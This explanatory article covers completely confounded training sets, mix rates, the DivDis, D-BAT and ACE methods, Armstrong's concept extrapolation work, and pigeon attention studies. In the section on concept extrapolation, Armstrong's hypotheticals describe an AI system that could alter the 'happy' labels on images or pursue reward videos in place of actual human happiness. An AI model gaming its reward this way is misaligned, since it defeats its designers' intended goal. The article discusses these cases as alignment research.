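# Completely confounded training sets as tests of concept extrapolation

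## What a completely confounded training set is

A completely confounded training set is a set of labelled examples in which two or more features each predict the label perfectly. A program trained on such a set can get every example right by relying on any one of those features, and the labels don't show which one its designers intended. Machine learning researchers build these sets on purpose, then test the trained program on examples where the features predict different labels to see which feature its answers follow. Many papers call the same situation complete spurious correlation.

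Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use cows and camels as their running example. Suppose that every labelled photograph of a cow has grass in the background and every labelled photograph of a camel has sand. One classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) could go by the animal and another by the background alone, and both would label all of these photographs correctly. The first would label a cow in the desert "cow" and the second would label it "camel", so knowing the correct label for that one photograph is enough to tell which classifier to keep.

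The animal here is the intended feature, the one the designer wants the program to use. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the training labels equally well but is not what the designer wants. Nothing in the photographs makes it spurious. Someone who wanted to sort landscapes could train on the same photographs, sorted into the same two groups, and the animal would then be the spurious feature. A cow on grass is an agreeing example, because both features indicate the same label, while a cow on sand is a conflicting example.

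### The three stages of the test

In the first stage, the learner trains on labelled data containing only agreeing examples. Researchers either build such data or remove the exceptions from an existing collection of photographs. To build it, they might join a handwritten digit to a picture of a vehicle, so that zeros always come with cars and ones with trucks.

The second stage introduces data in which the features separate. Experiments differ in when the learner first sees such data, which matters a good deal for interpreting their results. In some, it sees its first conflicting example in the final test. In others, it also trains on an unlabelled pool of inputs, some of them conflicting. A pool of cows and camels on both kinds of ground contains evidence that animal and background can vary separately, which the labelled photographs lacked, but it doesn't indicate which feature the designers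 meant. Lee and colleagues use this evidence by training several candidate classifiers at once, all of which must fit the labels while giving different answers on the pool. Choosing among the candidates, a step called disambiguation, requires information that the training labels do not contain.

The third stage is scoring. Researchers can score a single classifier on the intended feature alone, by how often it names the animal correctly when the background suggests a different one, or they can score a set of candidates on whether it recovers both features, with one candidate following the animal and another the background. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, treat recovering both features as a separate problem, which they call diverse generalisation. They match each candidate to one feature and add up the errors each makes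 on its matched feature. A perfect score means that the learner has found both concepts, though someone still has to choose between them.

Some published scores fall between these two. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, train several candidates and report how well the best one does on the intended feature, assuming that an oracle (a perfect chooser) picks it. They focus on whether the right classifier is among the candidates, because careful choosing cannot help if it is missing. That is reasonable, but the resulting score is an upper bound on what a user of the method could expect. Lee and colleagues instead usually obtain true labels for the 16 images from the new data on which the candidates differ most, and keep the candidate that gets the most right.

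### Measuring how often the features disagree

The difficulty of the test and the significance of a given score depend on the number of conflicting examples. For example, a pool of 100 unlabelled images might fall into four groups that the experimenter knows but the learner does not.

| Group | Images | Label by animal | Label by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 40 | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | 40 | camel | camel |
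| Cow on sand | 12 | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | 8 | camel | cow |

The mix rate is the share of conflicting examples, here (12 + 8) / 100 = 0.2. Daniels and colleagues define it as the probability that at least two features indicate different labels on an input from the new data, so it also covers sets with more than two features. They also give each conflicting combination its own rate, which is 0.12 for cows on sand and 0.08 for camels on grass. Two yes-or-no features allow two such combinations, and three features allow six. At a mix rate of 0, the pool is as confounded as the training set, and at 1, the features conflict on every image. At 0.5, if the four groups are equal in size, the background carries no information about the animal.

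On the pool in the table, a classifier that uses only the background gets 80 of the 100 animals right and all 20 conflicting images wrong. Its accuracy on the intended feature is always one minus the mix rate, so it would reach 90% on a pool with a mix rate of 0.1 and 50% on one with a mix rate of 0.5. Many papers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handles worst. The background classifier's worst-group accuracy is zero at any mix rate above zero.

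Scores for recovering both features need the same care. Suppose two candidates both classify by background. If one is matched to the background and scores 100%, and the other is matched to the animal and scores 80%, the pair averages 90% even though neither has learned anything about animals. Daniels and colleagues report the gain over standard training, which fits one model to minimise its average error on the labelled data (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). Where standard training also produces a model that follows the background, this comparison removes most of the unearned score.

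Papers differ in which quantity they report. Benoit and colleagues use a "spurious ratio", the proportion of examples on which the spurious feature and the true label agree. For the pool above it is 0.8. With two features, the spurious ratio equals one minus the mix rate, so the scales run in opposite directions. A spurious ratio of 1 is complete confounding, a ratio of 0 is constant conflict, and the two measures are equal only at 0.5. A single experiment can also have different values for the pool and the test set. Benoit and colleagues, for example, vary the spurious ratio of the pool and hold the test set at 0.5.

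### Complete and merely strong correlation

Daniels and colleagues point out that most research on spurious features deals with incomplete correlation, where the labelled data include some conflicting examples. Even a few conflicting examples change the problem.

Suppose that 980 of 1,000 labelled photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the other 20 show cows on sand or camels on grass. A classifier that goes by the background is wrong on those 20, an error rate of 2%, which is easy to miss in an average. If each of the 20 exceptions is counted 49 times, together they weigh as much as the other 980. The background classifier's error rate then rises to 50%, while a classifier that goes by the animal still makes no errors. Training on the reweighted data therefore pushes the model strongly towards using the animal. Some methods of this kind require a person to mark the exceptions,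 and others do not.

Without the 20 exceptions, the method no longer works, because the animal classifier and the background classifier both have zero error on every remaining photograph and no set of weights can separate them. The basis for choosing between them has to come from elsewhere. It could be an unlabelled pool, a few labels collected later, or the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one solution among those that fit the data equally well.

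Good results under strong correlation therefore may not carry over to complete confounding. Lee and colleagues found that many recent methods for making models robust to shifts in the data help on the usual benchmarks but fail when the ambiguity is more severe. They attribute the failure to the methods searching for only one solution, as standard training does.

### Concept extrapolation and model splintering

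Part of the interest in these tests comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who went on to the company Aligned AI, has worked on what happens to a goal when the features or concepts that define it break down. He calls this model splintering in AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Concept extrapolation is the work of extending those concepts to situations where their original definitions no longer fit.

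Armstrong's examples are mostly from physics. The meaning of energy changed slightly with relativity, but the new concept clearly developed from the old one. Other concepts have more than one successor. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in thermodynamics and to the study of how warmth feels, and the old word doesn't belong exclusively to either. Armstrong places all such cases on a continuum, from fundamental changes in how we understand the world to a car in a new colour.

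He also gives a toy example much closer to the cows and camels. An AI system receives its reward based on labelled images, in which smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have the word "sad". Later the system gains the ability to change the writing, so it could produce an unsmiling face with "happy" across it. Whether that deserves the reward depends on which feature the label stood for, a question that didn't matter while the face and the word always matched.

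Daniels and colleagues, including Armstrong, define concept extrapolation narrowly enough to test it. They define it as the problem of producing a classifier that reproduces the desired concept on new data, using only labelled examples from the original setting and unlabelled examples from the new one. This problem has no unique answer when the training set is completely confounded. They therefore aim first for a set of candidate classifiers that covers all the confounded concepts, and then use a few labels to find the right one.

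Armstrong wanted such tests because the theory had reached a point where his group needed experience of what extrapolation looks like and how it can work, which could then inform the theory. They began with images for that purpose, though he says image classification has no special relevance to the task. Armstrong knows of no argument that human values must extend safely to radically new circumstances, or that they must fail to. He describes the difficulty of extending them as "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one".

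In a task that Armstrong calls double MNIST, each image has one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero also predicts the label, as does every other stroke, so the images contain hundreds of usable features. Which of them are worth telling apart depends on the unlabelled pool. If the pool has zeros above ones, the useful split is between top and bottom. If it has digits that combine the left half of one with the right half of another, the useful split is between left and right. So which features are called "the two features" of a confounded set depends partly on how its makers chose to separate them.

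The tests also cover only the easier end of Armstrong's continuum, where no one disputes the correct label. A cow in the desert, for example, is still a cow. A concept like temperature can be extended in two legitimate ways, so a test of it would have no agreed answer to score against.

### The same design with pigeons

Psychologists used this design decades before anyone tried it on neural networks. *Multiple feature use in pigeons’ category discrimination* lists studies from the 1960s and early 1970s in which several dimensions of a stimulus each predicted reward perfectly. One is G. S. Reynolds's 1961 paper "Attention in the Pigeon".

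Vila and Monroy (2015), in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*, describe an experiment in which Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck at a key. Pecking sometimes brought a reward when the key showed a white triangle on a red background, but never when it showed a white circle on a green background. Shape and colour thus predicted reward equally well. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the rewards and presented the parts separately, each shape on a black background and each colour with no shape. One bird pecked more at the triangle, and the other pecked more at the red. Both pecked little at the circle or the green.

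Two birds with the same training had learned to respond to different features, and Vila and Monroy note that the experiment does not explain why. In a second experiment, Reynolds added a lamp at the side. The triangle earned the reward when the lamp was green, and the red earned it when the lamp was yellow. Which feature controlled the pecking then came to depend on the yellow lamp and its brightness, so an extra signal could determine which feature the birds used when the original training had not.

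Two pigeons are a small sample, and later experiments did not find the even split. Farthing and Hearst (1970) and Kendall and Mills (1979) found that colour controlled pecking more strongly than shape. In Vila and Monroy's version with people, four psychology students had to escape from a collapsing Maya temple on a computer screen by clicking on a hidden spot. The right angle of a triangle and a purple glyph beside it both marked the spot, and all four students relied more on the glyph. When a second experiment varied the colour, participants relied more on the triangle.

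In 1976, Wilkie and Mason changed the test instead. They trained pigeons on shape and colour together, then measured how quickly the birds learned a new discrimination with each part alone. They found that both parts could control the pecking, so a pigeon that ignores the triangle when it appears alone may still have learned about it.

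## What the labels leave undecided

The animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to what Lee and colleagues call a near-optimal set. Its definition starts from a class F of classifiers that a learner could end up with, such as every setting of a neural network's weights, and from the source distribution, the population that the labelled photographs come from. The risk L(f) of a classifier f is its average loss on that population. If a wrong answer costs one and a right answer costs nothing, the risk is simply the error rate. For a small tolerance ε, the near-optimal set contains every classifier whose risk is at most ε:

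F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

Every classifier in the set generalises in the ordinary sense, to new photographs from the same source as the training data. This excludes any classifier that has memorised its training photographs and fails on new ones.

Researchers usually compare classifiers on held-out data, which are labelled examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Such data reveal memorising, but they cannot separate two members of the near-optimal set. When two classifiers give different answers for a photograph, at least one is wrong, so if each is wrong on at most 1% of photographs, they can differ on at most 2%. Under complete confounding, the animal classifier and the background classifier are never wrong on the source, so they never differ there, and more photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand would not separate them.

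Sorting the data by origin may not help either. Some methods compare several environments (batches of data collected under different conditions) and look for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that the stable features can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data, if the spurious correlation does not vary distinguishably between environments. For example, if every cow on every farm stands on grass, photographs from ten farms are no more useful for separating cows from grass than photographs from one.

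### The choice comes from inductive bias

Suppose two designers use the same learner and the same labelled photographs, one to sort animals and the other to sort landscapes. Apart from chance variation, they get the same classifier. On any conflicting photograph, its answer is right for one designer and wrong for the other. If it scores 90% on conflicting photographs for the first designer, it scores 10% for the second, so no training procedure can raise both scores at once.

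A high score from a learner that had only the labels is therefore evidence that its inductive bias favoured the concept one of the designers intended. Someone may have chosen the network because it tends to recognise objects before scenery, but then that choice, not the labels, supplied the information about which concept was intended.

Benoit and colleagues cite earlier findings that standard training converges on whichever solution best fits the learner's biases. Training several networks from different random starting points does little to change this, because they all share the same biases. Lee and colleagues tried this on a toy problem with three input dimensions, and the models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three.

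The near-optimal set can be very large. In a simpler version of the toy problem, the inputs are points on a plane. The training points of one class all lie in the upper left quarter, and those of the other class all lie in the lower right. Any vertical, horizontal or upward-sloping line through the centre separates the classes perfectly. These infinitely many classifiers differ only in the other two quarters, where there are no training points.

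To make the set manageable, Lee and colleagues treat two classifiers as the same if they give the same answer on every item in an unlabelled pool. The pool described earlier has 100 photographs, 80 agreeing and 20 conflicting. Every classifier with zero error on the source gets the 80 right. If the class F is flexible enough, these classifiers can label the 20 conflicting photographs in any way, which allows 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. One combination follows the animal throughout and one follows the background. The rest follow neither consistently, and most match no rule a person would think of.

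Lee and colleagues argue that a learner's beliefs should cover the set as fully as possible, because the source data give no sufficient reason to prefer one member. Their method approximates this with a few classifiers trained to differ on the pool. They hope that if the classifiers are spread widely enough, one will be close to what the designer meant.

### Diverse classifiers that are all wrong

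Disagreement among classifiers does not guarantee that any of them is accurate on new inputs. Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues states that, for yes-or-no classification of n new inputs, there is a set of 2n − 1 classifiers in which any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none gets more than half right. If the network is flexible enough, all of them can also fit the training data perfectly.

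The smallest case has two new inputs, both with the true label 1, and three classifiers.

| Classifier | Answer on input 1 | Answer on input 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 50% |

A and B agree only on the first input, A and C agree only on the second, and B and C agree on neither. Every pair therefore agrees on no more than half the inputs, which is within the limit. The correct combination of answers is the only one missing from the table, so no classifier scores above 50%.

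For larger n, Benoit and colleagues use a Hadamard code, a list of 2n strings of zeros and ones, each n digits long, in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Each string represents one classifier's answers. They pick one string, find the positions where it differs from the true labels, and flip those positions in every string on the list. The chosen string now matches the true labels, and the number of differences between any two strings is unchanged, so each of the other 2n − 1 strings differs from the true labels in at least half of its positions. With four inputs whose true labels are 1111, the other seven strings are 0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 and 1100. The first gets every answer wrong, and the other six get half of them right.

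The count of 2n − 1 holds only when a code of the right length exists, as it does for every power of two and for many other multiples of four. With three inputs, at most three classifiers can meet the conditions, but the formula gives five. The argument still holds, because a suitable code exists for n = 20, the number of conflicting photographs in the pool. There can therefore be 39 mutually diverse classifiers, none of which sorts those animals better than a coin toss.

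This proves that bad sets exist but does not show that training tends to find them. A network is unlikely to label cows according to a Hadamard code. Benoit and colleagues conclude more narrowly that diversity alone cannot explain why two classifiers are enough to find a good one in most published experiments, where the test sets contain far more than two images. The classifiers must also be biased towards rules that carry over to the new data. Adding classifiers until they cover every possibility is impractical, since each further input doubles the number of possible labellings.

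They also looked for the bias directly, using the agreement score, which is the share of unseen inputs on which two networks agree after training separately on the same labelling. A high score means that the labelling follows a pattern that this kind of network readily learns. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two groups of five and added a completely confounded second labelling. The intended labelling had an agreement score of 0.83, and one with random labels on the new data scored 0.63. Classifiers from two diversification methods scored 0.81 and 0.82, so they also followed patterns that the network learns readily. These were mostly the wrong patterns, since the classifiers got only 57% and 60% of the intended labels right on test data where chance was 50%. How often the right pattern appears depends heavily on the network's architecture and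 pretraining.

### Information that can break the tie

Labelling conflicting examples is the most direct remedy, but a designer can also use unlabelled conflicting examples, inspect what each classifier responds to, describe the intended concept in words, or draw on prior knowledge.

Unlabelled conflicting examples can narrow down the possible concepts but can't determine which one is intended, because a designer who wants animals and a designer who wants landscapes could supply exactly the same pool. The pool also has to be available during training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a thesis, objects that disagreement-based methods need a particular test distribution, which may not be known in advance.

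Inspection can work on the original training data. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a vehicle, one candidate responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, although both gave the same label. Anyone who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could choose between the candidates using a single training image. Lee and colleagues suggest that the comparison could be automated using existing outlines of the objects in a photograph. Grad-CAM would be less useful for telling whether a classifier relies on an object's shape or its colour, since both occupy the same part of the image.

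A description in words, such as "sort by the animal and ignore the ground", would distinguish the two designers, but it only helps a system that can already connect the word "animal" to the right part of the picture. A programmer can instead build the same instruction into the data by masking out the backgrounds. The thesis mentions this remedy for cows on grass but adds that the equivalent may not be clear for general tasks like language modelling.

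Prior knowledge is everything a learner brings to a test, including what it learned from other data, and it can make the test much easier than it looks. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, describes a classifier that is trained on wolves photographed in snow and then calls any animal on a light background a wolf. A well-trained image model could probably avoid this mistake because it has already seen many wolves and dogs elsewhere. Armstrong does not count that as generalising beyond the training data, since the extra data put the test within what the model already knows.

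### How many labels it takes

Lee and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen labels from the new data are enough to find the best of N candidates. Let D be the gap in accuracy between the best candidate and the second best, and let d be the acceptable probability of picking the wrong one. The number of labels is

m = 2(log 2N − log d) / D²

where the logarithms are natural. The proof begins by asking how the choice could go wrong. If every candidate's measured accuracy is within D/2 of its true accuracy, the best candidate still comes out on top. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random samples strays from its true value, puts the probability of a larger error at no more than 2exp(−mD²/2) for each candidate. For N candidates the total is at most 2N exp(−mD²/2). Setting this equal to d and solving for m gives the formula.

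With two candidates, a 5% risk of failure and a gap of 0.5, the bound is 2(log 4 − log 0.05) / 0.25 = 35.06, so 36 labels are enough. Adding candidates raises this number slowly, and 63 labels are enough for 64 candidates. Shrinking the gap raises it much faster. If one candidate follows the animal perfectly and the other follows the background perfectly, the gap equals the mix rate. At the earlier pool's mix rate of 0.2, the bound rises to 220 labels, and at 0.1 it reaches 877.

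These figures are guarantees that allow for candidates with errors of all kinds, and easy cases need far fewer labels. If one candidate always follows the animal and the other always follows the background, one labelled photograph in which the two conflict is enough to tell them apart. At a mix rate of 0.5, five randomly chosen photographs have about a 97% chance of including one. At a mix rate of 0.2, 14 photographs have about a 96% chance.

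One label is enough to choose between the candidates if they disagree on the labelled photograph, and searching for such a photograph avoids relying on chance to find one. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with digits and vehicles, a single well-chosen label identified the better candidate, while random labelling worked with 32 labels. Random labelling is more convenient in one respect, because people can do it before anyone has trained the candidates.

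Real candidates make mistakes, so relying on one label is risky. If the better candidate is right on 90% of the photographs where the two differ, choosing by a single label gives the worse one 10% of the time, and choosing by a majority of three gives it about 3%. Adding labels doesn't help with a set like the one in the table above, where the best candidate is right half the time.

### Whether good extrapolations are few

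Over a million labellings fit the pool of photographs, but a person would seriously consider only a handful. Armstrong is optimistic about concept extrapolation for a similar reason. In the 2022 AXRP interview, he says that the space of possible extrapolations is always huge and growing, but the space of useful and acceptable ones is not.

He thinks an extrapolation is easiest to find when the everyday concept approximates something simple in the underlying laws, as often happens in physics. Human values, in his view, are instead pieces of preference that often contradict one another, with no true essence behind them. Even so, he says the declaration that "all men are created equal" led fairly directly to votes for women, which went well beyond what its writers intended. Legal equality, he says, distilled many inconsistent feelings about fairness into one workable principle.

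Armstrong's more technical example is an AI system that is rewarded for videos of happy people. The hypothesis that the goal is the videos themselves fits the training data perfectly. The hypothesis that the goal is to make actual people happy fits a little less well, but far better than any hypothesis about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. A system with a good model of the world might therefore have the right goal near the top of its list of hypotheses. Armstrong strongly believes this but says he has not proved it.

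The historical examples are better evidence that a concept has few good extrapolations than that it has only one. Armstrong acknowledges that people who started again from the same feelings about fairness might reach a different principle. He also mentions the ancient Greek elements, which have no real successor in modern physics.

Daniel Filan, the host, pressed Armstrong on how a system would exclude the bad extrapolations. The record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a new length almost every day. Past data can't rule out that someone who has always wanted a high bank balance will want a low one once the record reaches a certain length. Armstrong agreed that concepts are constantly splintering in this sense, but replied that a real preference of that kind should leave traces in what the person says and does, and that a system should ignore the possibility if there are no such traces.

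Armstrong compared these cases to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue". Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, offer a principled way to prefer green. They assume that experience comes already divided into features, such as sights and sounds, and favour hypotheses that depend on the fewest features. This favours a rule that uses colour alone over one that uses colour and the date. The same reasoning favours a preference about money over one about money and Bitcoin.

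Preferring sparse hypotheses does not help with the cows and camels, because the animal rule and the background rule each depend on one feature. Aaronson and colleagues also prove that sparse hypotheses generalize to new data if the old and new data overlap enough on the features that matter and the features the hypothesis uses. If someone wants an animal classifier but has a background classifier, the photographs in which animal and background conflict break that condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

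Filan also objected to Armstrong's suggestion that a system could cautiously combine several extrapolations instead of choosing one. Armstrong had said that most ways of weighing art against human lives lead to a world that contains both. Filan pointed out that no compromise exists between wanting a high balance and wanting a low one. Armstrong conceded that cautious combination fails for directly opposed values and called it a placeholder rather than a full method.

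Filan then asked why averaging would not cancel everything. If one extrapolation values human happiness tomorrow as much as today and another gives it an equal negative value, the average is zero. Armstrong answered that a sudden loss of value and a sudden doubling are equally plausible departures from the past, so they cancel and leave the original value in place. The result depends on which departures a system includes and how it weights them. Filan suggested that this amounts to a prior over concepts. Armstrong said he would base such a prior on simplicity, on the absence of sudden reversals elsewhere in human values, and on people's preferences about what their preferences should be. These are reasonable grounds, but they add information about people that the original examples did not contain.

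In 2026 Armstrong distinguished facts from values more sharply. Scientists could refine the concept of heat and abandon the idea of a vital force, because they only needed concepts that worked. An AI system told to prevent suffering cannot abandon the concept of suffering when its model of the world changes. He argues that unlimited observation and computing power would eventually settle the factual questions, but that extending values "involves moral choices that don't come free from mere observations". He also says it is a judgement call whether these problems belong together and have a common solution.

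Armstrong sees asking people to choose among the candidates as a stopgap for current systems. He told Filan that getting the right extrapolation onto the list is harder than choosing it, and that most of the problem is solved once a system is choosing between videos of happy people and actual happy people. Filan replied that the system would first have to filter out the crazy extrapolations, and Armstrong agreed that a list of just those two was a simplification.

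## Three training methods and the disagreement each assumes

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE have been tested more than any other methods of training candidate classifiers on completely confounded data. Each minimises the sum of two losses. The first measures the candidates' errors on the labelled data, and the second compares their answers on the unlabelled pool. The methods differ mainly in this second loss, and each version of it suits only some mix rates. In the examples below, class 1 is "cow", class 0 is "camel", and logarithms are natural.

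### DivDis: independent answers

*Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee and colleagues, introduced DivDis, a method that trains one neural network with several small classifiers, called heads. The body of the network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and each head turns that list into an answer. The heads share every weight except those in the last layer, so adding one takes little extra computation.

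At each training step, the network processes a batch of labelled photographs and a batch from the pool. On the labelled batch, each head incurs the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. On the pool batch, each pair of heads incurs a loss equal to the mutual information between their answers:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

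Here p(a, b) is the share of photographs on which the first head outputs a and the second outputs b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. The sum runs over all pairs of outputs. The result is zero when the heads are statistically independent, meaning one head's output gives no information about the other's.

The earlier pool had 40 cows on grass, 40 camels on sand, 12 cows on sand and 8 camels on grass. If both heads follow the background, their mutual information on this pool is 0.69. If one follows the animal and the other follows the background, it is 0.20. The loss therefore favours the correct pair over two copies of the background classifier. But to reduce the mutual information to zero, the heads would have to differ on about half of the photographs, including some cows on grass and camels on sand, where the labels require both heads to give the same answer.

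Lee and colleagues chose to make the heads' answers independent rather than simply opposite, because two heads can give opposite answers while using the same feature. If the first head used the background, a second could also use it and give the opposite answer on every photograph in the pool. Their mutual information would be as high as that of two identical heads, since each head's answer could still be predicted from the other's.

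A head could also achieve independence by answering "cow" for the whole pool, because a constant answer carries no information. DivDis discourages this with a third loss, which penalizes a head when its share of each answer on the pool differs from the share the user expects. If the user expects half cows and half camels, a head that always answers "cow" incurs a penalty of 0.69. The expected share usually comes from the training labels, and it can be wrong for the pool. If 80% of the pool were cows, a perfect animal classifier would incur a penalty of 0.19 under the same half-and-half expectation. Lee and colleagues found that performance was not very sensitive to this setting, and on some tasks they also tried leaving the penalty out.

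On the two-dimensional toy problem, the loss on the labels fell first, and at that point both heads resembled the classifier that standard training finds. The mutual information fell later, as the heads became less alike.

Once training ends, the user chooses a head by labelling the few photographs on which the heads differ most. To find them, DivDis adds up the differences between the heads' predicted probabilities for each photograph in the pool. For example, two heads that give "cow" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 differ by 0.7.

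### D-BAT: a second model that opposes the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) in *Agree to Disagree*. D-BAT trains separate networks in sequence. The first learns from the labelled data by standard training and then stays fixed. The second learns from the same labels, with an added loss that penalises agreement with the first on the pool.

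If the models give class 1 probabilities of p₁ and p₂ for an input, the agreement loss is

A = −log [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose the first model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a photograph showing a cow, and the second assigns 0.8. The probability of different answers is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the loss is −log 0.26, or about 1.35. If the second model lowers its probability to 0.2, the probability of different answers rises to 0.74 and the loss falls to about 0.30. If both models are certain and agree, the loss is infinite.

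Pagliardini and colleagues justify this loss with a worst-case argument. They assume that some classifier is right on both the training data and the new data. That classifier is unknown, but it must be among those that fit the training labels, so the first model's error on the new data cannot exceed its greatest disagreement there with any of them. Training the second model to fit the labels and disagree with the first as much as possible on the new data is a way to search for the classifier that disagrees most. If the first model has learned the wrong feature, the second may be close to the right one.

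Their Theorem 3.1 shows this working in a small case. Colour and shape each take the value 0 or 1, and in the training data both always equal the label. The first model follows colour. The pool contains only the two conflicting combinations, in equal numbers. The second model must disagree with the first on the pool, answering 0 when colour is 1 and shape is 0, and 1 when colour is 0 and shape is 1. It must also fit the labels when colour and shape match. The only classifier that does both follows shape. The proof depends on the pool containing no examples where colour and shape match, since the second model could not disagree with the first on those without contradicting the labels.

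The user must choose the weight of the agreement loss. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights from 1 down to 0.000001, with smaller values for larger networks and for pools that resembled the training data. A large network can disagree with the first model without learning a new feature. If the pool photographs came from a different camera, the second model could recognise the camera and reverse the first model's answers only on those photographs. This is the reversed copy that Lee and colleagues wanted to rule out. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to promote diversity when telling the pool from the training data is easier than learning another feature.

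They also tried making a pool by shifting training points slightly until the two models disagreed. This worked for points on a plane, but they concluded that it does not work for images and deep networks, since tiny changes to the input can change a network's answer.

Training in sequence requires another full network for every extra candidate, but the first candidate is always the one that standard training would have produced. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained two models at once on a toy problem, both models were more complicated than the simplest solution. The researchers consider that solution worth keeping because no one knows in advance whether the simplest feature is the spurious one.

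### ACE: disagreement on a selected few

Daniels and colleagues published ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, in 2025 as a method for yes-or-no classification of images and text. (Aligned AI used an earlier ACE on agents in the video game CoinRun but has not disclosed how that one worked.) Like DivDis, the published version trains two heads on one network. Its loss applies only to the part of the pool where the heads already disagree most.

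Two heads can disagree in two ways. The first can answer "cow" and the second "camel", or the reverse. For each photograph, ACE multiplies the heads' probabilities to get the chance of each combination. If the heads give "cow" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of cow-then-camel is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they give 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

ACE then ranks the photographs by each chance and selects the top k in each ranking. To set k, the user assumes a lower bound for the mix rate. By default, ACE splits this bound equally between the two kinds of disagreement, multiplies each half by the number of photographs, and rounds down. For a pool of 1,000 photographs and a bound of 0.1, each half is 0.05, so k is 50. ACE therefore selects 100 photographs and applies no loss to the other 900. In practice, it selects again in every training batch. With the same bound and 64 unlabelled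 images in a batch, k is 3.

Each selected photograph receives a provisional label, or pseudo-label, for each head. A photograph in the cow-then-camel list gets "cow" for the first head and "camel" for the second, and the loss is the sum of the two heads' ordinary cross-entropy losses on those labels. If the heads give "cow" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, this loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.8, or about 0.33, and it falls as each head becomes more certain of its label. D-BAT would also apply a loss of 1.35 to the photograph with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but ACE would probably not select that photograph, since others would rank above it.

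The bound starts at zero and rises in equal steps to its final value. If it takes five passes through the data to reach 0.1, k for the pool of 1,000 rises from 10 to 20, 30, 40 and 50. Training therefore starts with the heads' clearest disagreements and extends to less clear cases. Daniels and colleagues found that this schedule helped most when the final bound was above the true mix rate.

Pushing the heads towards certainty also tends to move their boundaries into the gaps between clusters of similar photographs, because a boundary through a dense cluster leaves many photographs near the line, where the heads are unsure. Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts also divide along these gaps, so they expect the heads to learn whole concepts more often than mixtures of two. DivDis has no comparable pressure towards certainty.

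A user who knows more about the pool can build that knowledge into ACE. If conflicts can occur in only one direction, the user can drop the other ranking. Doing so also identifies the heads, because it fixes in advance which one will output "no" when they conflict.

### Which mix rate suits which loss

Daniels and colleagues compared the three losses by asking whether the correct pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible loss on the pool. A loss with this property is called proper. Their propositions cover two yes-or-no concepts that agree on all the labelled data.

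| Method | Its loss on the pool is lowest when | The correct pair achieves this when |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | the heads' answers are statistically independent | the mix rate is what two unrelated features would produce |
| D-BAT | the models give opposite answers on every input | the mix rate is 1 |
| ACE | the heads confidently disagree on the selected inputs | each kind of conflict is at least as common as its assumed lower bound |

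The proof for DivDis starts from the fact that mutual information is never negative and is zero only under independence. If 80% of a pool were cows and 70% of the backgrounds were grass, independence would require cows on sand to make up 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of the pool and camels on grass 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The loss would then be proper only at a mix rate of 0.38, the sum of the two. If either feature divides the pool equally, the required rate is always 0.5.

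Changing the mix rate of an unbalanced pool can also change the rate that independence requires. Daniels and colleagues used a version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which the two features were hair colour and gender and one kind of conflict was 49 times as common as the other. The required rate was 0.40 at a mix rate of 0.1 and 0.59 at a mix rate of 0.5. The actual and required rates were equal only at 0.75.

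D-BAT's agreement loss reaches its minimum of zero only if the models disagree with certainty on every input in the pool. The animal classifier and the background classifier disagree on every input only at a mix rate of 1. If both are certain, a single cow on grass in the pool makes their loss infinite. A background classifier and its exact reverse, if equally certain, still have a loss of zero.

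ACE's loss is proper over a range of mix rates. If the pool contains at least k examples of each kind of conflict, the correct pair can rank them first and match all their pseudo-labels. This condition applies to each kind separately, so a bound can be too high even when it equals the overall mix rate. The earlier pool of 100 has a mix rate of 0.2 but only 8 photographs of camels on grass. A bound of 0.2, divided equally, would require 10 photographs of each kind, so ACE would have to select two others and give them wrong pseudo-labels. A bound of 0.1 would require only five of each.

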